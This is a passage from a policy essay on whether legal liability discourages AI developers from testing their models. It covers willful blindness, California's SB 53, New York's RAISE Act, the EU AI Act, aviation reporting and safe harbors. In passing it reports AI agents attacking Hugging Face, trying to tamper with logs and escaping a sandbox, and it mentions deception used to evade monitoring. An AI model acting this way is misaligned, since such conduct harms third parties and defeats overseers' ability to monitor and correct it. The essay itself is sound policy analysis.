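Patent law provides a cleaner test of the theory. American courts can triple the damages if a company infringes a patent willfully, which generally requires that it knew about the patent. Lawyers at many technology companies have therefore advised engineers not to read other companies' patents. Cost can't explain this advice, because anyone can read a patent for free. Strict liability hasn't prevented it either. A company that directly infringes a patent owes ordinary damages whether or not it knew about the patent, so the engineers avoid reading only because knowledge can increase the damages. This supports Ramakrishnan's first objection. But an engineer who doesn't read patents can usually still design a good product, whereas a developer that doesn't test its agent may be unable to sell it.

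Meta's experience with social media is the closest comparison to AI. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, made public internal research that included evidence that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Plaintiffs in later lawsuits alleged that Meta had stopped a study in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it ended the study because the method was flawed. In 2025 current and former employees told Congress that company lawyers had blocked or altered research into children's safety in virtual reality, which Meta denied.

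In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found Meta liable in cases about harm to young users, and the Los Angeles jury added punitive damages. Both juries had seen internal documents, and much of the plaintiffs' case was that Meta had learned of dangers and put growth first. The verdicts show the risk of learning about a danger and not acting, though another company's lawyers might conclude that Meta should have done less research. The verdicts don't show what the juries would have done if Meta had never studied its users. Parents, teachers and outside researchers had been warning about social media for years, and a jury might well have decided that a company of Meta's size should have investigated.

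### Have AI developers chosen not to look?

The evidence that AI developers have avoided testing mostly concerns rushed testing. The Raine family and, as Ramakrishnan notes, many other plaintiffs allege that OpenAI hurried its testing of GPT-4o because it was racing Google. They don't allege that its lawyers feared what the tests would show. A company trying to protect itself in court is unlikely to rush its tests, because a rushed test gives plaintiffs evidence of carelessness and the company little evidence of safety.

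Apollo Research's three days with GPT-6 Astra could be interpreted the same way. But a developer determined to stay ignorant would not have invited an outside group, particularly one free to call the results inconclusive.

Developers have also published a good deal that could hurt them in court. OpenAI disclosed its worst forecasting error and let outside investigators study the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic described its own models' conduct as reckless. If developers made every decision out of fear of liability, their lawyers would have kept most of this from the public.

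These disclosures are not a random sample of what the companies know. Hugging Face had already discovered the attack and told OpenAI about it, so OpenAI could not realistically have stayed silent. OpenAI kept the right to redact the investigators' report, and California alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public material. A developer may also publish its general findings freely but avoid studying a particular profitable feature that might be harmful.

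Reputation could explain both the openness and the gaps. Ramakrishnan cites a book reporting that several studies found the reputational damage from lawsuits deterred companies more than the payments did. A developer that wants hospitals and banks to trust its agents has reason to publish careful tests and hold back an embarrassing one. Regulation also matters, since some developers now have to publish their safety protocols. Cost better explains a missing test that needs tens of millions of runs than one that needs 50 questions.

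Better evidence would come from tests that are cheap, well known and likely to produce unwelcome results. If a developer ran every other test of that kind but repeatedly skipped the one for a suspected danger, cost and speed would not explain the omission very well. Messages showing that lawyers rather than engineers decided to skip it would be stronger evidence, but they are hard to obtain because companies can often withhold confidential legal advice even after someone sues.

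## Which rules would make looking the safer choice?

Lawyers who cancel a safety test because they fear its result may protect their company less than they hope. Under the doctrine of willful blindness, courts can treat someone who deliberately avoids confirming a fact as if they knew it. Other remedies either require developers to look for risks or change what they gain and lose by doing so.

### Deliberately not knowing

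The US Supreme Court defined willful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, wanted to make deep fryers for an American retailer. It bought a fryer made by SEB, a French competitor, in Hong Kong, where the product carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him it had copied the design. He didn't find SEB's patent and wrote a favorable opinion. SEB accused Pentalpha of inducing others to infringe the patent, which requires knowledge, and Pentalpha said it hadn't known about the patent.

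Pentalpha lost. Justice Alito's opinion set two conditions for willful blindness:

- The defendant believed that there was a high probability that the fact existed.
- The defendant took deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

A plaintiff who sues for negligence rarely needs this doctrine, because showing that the developer should have known is enough. The doctrine can matter when a claim requires actual knowledge, as California's nuisance claim against OpenAI may. Suppose an engineer reports that an agent very probably has a dangerous fault, and an executive cancels the test that would confirm it. A court could treat the company as having known about the fault, in which case canceling the test would not have protected it.

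The doctrine of willful blindness misses most of the cases in which a test would be useful. For the hypothetical agent, the lack of a forecast hurt a developer's defense most when the chance that the agent needed a safeguard was between about 5 and 21 percent, which no court would call a high probability. Leaving a test off the schedule is also less clearly a deliberate action to avoid knowledge than hiding the copied design from a lawyer was. Alito distinguished willful blindness from recklessness, in which a person knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and from negligence, in which the person should have known of it but didn't. A company that never became suspicious is at most negligent.

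The doctrine could even discourage engineers from putting suspicions in writing. A message that an agent probably has a fault would help prove the first condition, so a cautious lawyer might advise against writing one.

### Duties to test in American states

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how they respond to the results and how they use outside assessors. They must summarize their assessments and the results when they release a model, and regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment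 of risks from using their models internally.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a model's escape from control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The hypothetical agent does $50,000 of damage at a time, so the law would not require its developer to look for the fault. Because a risk must be foreseeable to count, the law also covers more risks as prediction improves.

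California's new AI safety law does not prescribe any particular test. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, says in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) that a company only has to pick its own "voluntary safety plan", follow it and be honest about it. A company that writes a vague plan has less to violate. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI called its own framework ambiguous. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the long-range autonomy at issue and was relying on substitute tests.

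AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a serious case for this flexibility, arguing that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A 2024 statute that listed the necessary tests would have left out the questions that reveal emergent misalignment.

SB 53 also makes it harder for a developer to reassure the public about risks it hasn't investigated. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. A company that had done no serious testing would struggle to show that calling its model safe was reasonable. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities, so an executive who cancels a test has to consider that one of them might make such a report.

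Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Late amendments cut that maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. Suppose the law did cover the hypothetical agent and the developer's framework promised a test for the fault. If a developer that stayed ignorant had a 20 percent chance of losing in court, skipping the test would save it $400,000, or $1 million if it expected the written record to triple its damages. A $1 million penalty would offset the smaller saving only if the state penalized at least 40 percent of violations, and the larger one only if it penalized all of them. With a $10 million penalty, 4 and 10 percent would be enough, respectively.

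New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, replacing the text she had signed the previous December. The Act now has the same thresholds as California's law and much of the same language (the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

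California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore can't delay a report in New York by refusing to draw a conclusion from facts it already has. But a developer that doesn't monitor its agents may never learn the facts that would start the 72-hour period.

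Illinois's SB 315 will require independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. KPMG describes these as annual compliance audits. Such an audit could reveal that a developer skipped a test it had promised, but might not show whether it had promised the right tests. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law does not require them.

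A company can also follow procedures while avoiding unwelcome facts. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the Japanese nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. That research found that the industry's governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance.

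A federal law could override all of these state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate the most advanced AI.

### An attack that OpenAI did not have to report

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and it recognizes four kinds:

- Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury.
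- Harm from a catastrophic risk.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.
- A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

The state said that the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes this partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations, but in the statute that exclusion applies only to deception. The high thresholds for harm are a bigger reason, since no deaths or injuries were reported and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

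A lawyer could have argued that the intrusion involved reportable deception. OpenAI's agents had tried to tamper with logs, and the evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But the state would also have needed evidence that this behavior materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

Hundreds of agents could therefore attack another company without triggering a duty to report under the state's main AI safety law. KQED points out that officials cannot know how often similar incidents happen at companies that choose not to mention them. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho it was a mistake to choose that law over a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed.

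In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request may have been sincere, but it was also in OpenAI's interest, because a company that has already disclosed an embarrassing failure gains from a rule that makes its competitors disclose theirs.

Lower reporting thresholds would give officials more information, but could also penalize the most careful developers. If companies have to report only what they discover, the company that monitors its agents most closely will file the most reports. A reporting duty therefore works better when companies also have a duty to monitor.

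Reports can also change what other developers should know. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymized information about critical safety incidents. If a report became public and described a new kind of failure, developers would find it harder to call that failure unforeseeable.

### Europe's duty to evaluate

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring developers to look. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Kierans and colleagues explain that the Act presumes a model has the high-impact capabilities that qualify it for this label if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

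Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it using protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the Act refers to the state of the art, the standard rises as methods improve, without any change to the text.

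A code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognized way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They also agree to look for others. They generally have to bring in independent evaluators, and their evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behavior. This testing is especially valuable because liability does little to encourage exploratory research.

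The Act also has a much lower reporting threshold than SB 53. Serious harm to one person's health or to property can count as a serious incident. Under the code, the deadline for a first report ranges from 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

Europe's rules still leave gaps. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so OpenAI could argue that the Act did not apply to it. The fault in the hypothetical agent would probably not be a systemic risk, so Article 55 would probably not require a European developer to test for it. The developer might still have to report a wrecked machine if a regulator considered the damage serious.

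Regulators also need enough expertise to judge whether a company's evaluations reflect the state of the art, but much of that expertise is inside the companies they regulate.

### Protecting repairs and self-criticism

A developer required to test its models may still fear that the results will help someone sue it. American evidence law offers some protection by generally excluding later repairs as proof of earlier negligence, partly because companies might otherwise hesitate to fix problems.

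This rule protects the repair but often not the investigation behind it. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters Textron* (1986), a federal appeals court refused to extend the rule to tests the manufacturer ran after a helicopter crash. California's courts apply their version of the rule to negligence but not to strict product liability. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's supreme court thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would leave a dangerous product unrepaired, and risk many more lawsuits, just to avoid creating evidence for the current one. That reasoning would also apply to a company whose model has millions of users.

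Some companies have asked for a broader privilege that would keep their own critical reviews out of court. The idea goes back to *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal judge in Washington, D.C., refused to order a hospital to hand over the minutes of meetings where doctors had reviewed patients' treatment. He thought doctors would not speak frankly if their words could end up in a malpractice suit. Nearly every state now protects such medical reviews by statute.

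Courts have been much less willing to protect other industries. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured worker wanted the minutes of a ship's safety committee. The Ninth Circuit ruled that no privilege protected routine safety reviews, since companies have other reasons to conduct them. California's state courts cannot create new privileges, and one of them declined to recognize this one in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996), so a developer there would need the legislature to create it.

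Without such a privilege, a company may have its lawyers supervise sensitive tests and then claim that the results are confidential legal advice. Tobacco companies did this with some of their research. This practice can reduce safety, because engineers may never see the results they need to fix the product.

### Confidential reporting in aviation and medicine

Aviation rules protect people who report mistakes while still letting victims sue. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

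Two years later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and others send reports to NASA, which removes identifying details and warns the industry about dangers. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within 10 days, the FAA will generally waive the penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and it does not stop an injured passenger from suing.

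Denmark offers some of the best evidence that such protection encourages people to report. After a 2001 law made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and protected the people who filed them, the number of reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. More reports do not necessarily mean fewer accidents, though. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but partly because of better radar and cockpit warning systems.

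American medicine has a similar arrangement. Under a 2005 federal law, hospitals can send analyses of their mistakes to patient safety organizations, and courts generally can't make them disclose those analyses. The protection doesn't cover patients' medical records. In a 2019 government survey, about 80 percent of participating hospitals said the feedback had helped them prevent further harm, though this is their opinion rather than a measurement of injuries.

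The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters and that claims took less time to resolve. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan, but the results still give some reason to doubt that candor always increases liability.

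AI reports would be harder to keep anonymous than pilots' reports. Thousands of pilots could have made a particular mistake, but only a few companies train the most advanced models. Anyone in the field could probably guess which developer's agents had attacked a platform for sharing AI models. An AI reporting system would therefore have to rely more on legal protection for the reporter and less on removing names.

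### Safe harbors for audited developers

A safe harbor reduces liability for a company that meets certain conditions. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models. A developer could have used a model's certification as a defense in lawsuits over personal injuries and property damage. The bill stalled in a Senate committee that year.

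Kierans and colleagues suggest a similar bargain based on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. Developers would accept rigorous safety standards and federal certification in return for a limit on what they might owe. But Kierans and colleagues concede that a cap does not limit the harm itself. Victims or taxpayers would have to bear whatever the developer did not pay.

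A certificate can also reduce a developer's interest in new research. If a model passes its audit in January and the certificate protects the developer until December, the developer has less reason to run an inexpensive test for a new danger that researchers publish in March. Auditors may also compete for business by being lenient, since the companies they certify pay them. A safe harbor would be less risky if developers lost their protection by ignoring new evidence, but courts would then have to decide what the developers should have known, much as they do now.

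Connecticut's 2021 safe harbor for data breaches is narrower. It generally protects a company that follows a recognized cybersecurity framework from punitive damages, but the company still has to compensate people harmed by its negligence. A similar law for AI would reduce the risk of punitive damages, the greatest danger of keeping a written record, without limiting victims' ordinary claims.

Removing the extra damages would give the hypothetical developer most of the benefit of full immunity. It would cut the expected cost of testing by $600,000. Full immunity for harm that occurred despite the safeguard would cut it by $900,000, but victims would lose all compensation for that harm.

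### Extra damages for not looking

Legislators could instead make ignorance more expensive. Ramakrishnan sets out several possibilities that would apply after someone had successfully sued a developer:

- The developer would pay extra damages if it had not discovered and disclosed the harmful incident, or had not taken reasonable steps to do so.
- It would pay extra damages if it had not hired competent, independent experts to investigate that kind of risk periodically.
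- After certain catastrophes, its officers and directors would be personally liable if it had not hired such experts.
- The developer or its leaders would face penalties, extra damages or personal liability if it had caused a catastrophe that a comparable developer's precaution might plausibly have prevented.

The last proposal would give a competitor's safeguard more weight than it has under *The T. J. Hooper*, which lets a jury decide that the safeguard was unnecessary.

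The table compares these approaches for the hypothetical developer, which thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its agent has the fault. It assumes that a record of testing triples damages unless the law prevents this, and that a penalty for not testing would also triple them. The last column shows the probability of losing in court above which testing is cheaper for the developer than doing nothing.

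| Rule | Cost of testing | Cost of installing the safeguard without testing | Testing beats doing nothing above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $1.6 million | $1.3 million | 53% |
| No extra damages if it tests and fixes any fault | $1 million | $1.3 million | 33% |
| Full immunity if it tests and fixes any fault | $700,000 | $1.3 million | 23% |
| Triple damages for not looking | $1.6 million | $1.9 million | 18% |
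| Triple damages for not looking, and no extra damages if it tests and fixes any fault | $1 million | $1.9 million | 11% |

Under current law, the developer would do better to install the safeguard without testing than to test, but any of the other rules would make testing cheaper. Tripling the damages for ignorance does more than full immunity to discourage the developer from doing nothing, without taking compensation away from anyone.

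But a penalty that depends on a successful lawsuit has no effect if victims can't win one. Wendy Wagner identified this problem with toxic chemicals, where people can't prove what hurt them because too little is known about the chemicals. Extra damages would be more useful in a case about a wrecked machine than in one about a chatbot that might have contributed to somebody's depression. They could also encourage companies to commission superficial investigations, so courts would have to examine whether the investigations were competent.

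Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes would be enough, particularly for disasters that could bankrupt a developer. A company that expects a ruinous judgment has little more to lose, so it may take greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. Making executives personally liable could help, provided that neither the company nor its insurers could pay on their behalf.

Ramakrishnan therefore concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and must give independent experts or officials the power to check this work before anyone is harmed. In 2024 Ramakrishnan had instead suggested that detailed regulation might be premature and that tort law was the better way to govern AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged.

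### Candor or evidence for victims?

Rules that protect candor by keeping a developer's test results out of court can deprive victims of evidence they need. The best argument for such a privilege is that if fear of lawsuits would otherwise have stopped the developer from running a test, excluding the result leaves the victim no worse off. The developer may also fix the fault before it injures anyone else.

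However, a privilege also covers tests that developers would have run anyway. Suppose developers would test for 80 of 100 dangerous faults without a privilege and 90 with one. With the privilege, developers would learn about 10 more faults, but people injured by the other 80 would lose access to the test results. The trade would look much better if developers would test for only 10 faults without a privilege and 60 with one. A privilege is therefore easier to justify for exploratory research than for routine evaluations, which developers already need in order to sell a working product.

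Aviation law limits the loss to victims by separating facts from conclusions. Federal law prohibits people who sue for damages after a crash from using the National Transportation Safety Board's official accident reports, including its findings on probable cause, but they can generally use its investigators' factual reports. Similarly, a victim of an AI accident might receive the agent's logs and a chance to test the model, while the company's discussion of what it should have done differently stayed private.

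This distinction works less well for tests done before release. A behavioral forecast is partly a fact about the model and partly the developer's judgment, and it may be the only evidence of what the company expected. If a privilege covered the forecast, a plaintiff might be unable to prove that executives knew an agent would cause 1,200 serious incidents a year. Courts also generally don't let a party rely on evidence it refuses to show its opponent, so the developer could not use a favorable forecast to show it had been careful while keeping an unfavorable one secret.

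An AI version of Connecticut's rule would largely avoid this conflict. The jury would see the test results when deciding whether the developer had been negligent, but could not award punitive damages if the developer had responded reasonably to the results. Ford would have gained nothing from such a rule, because it sold the Pinto without acting on its crash tests.
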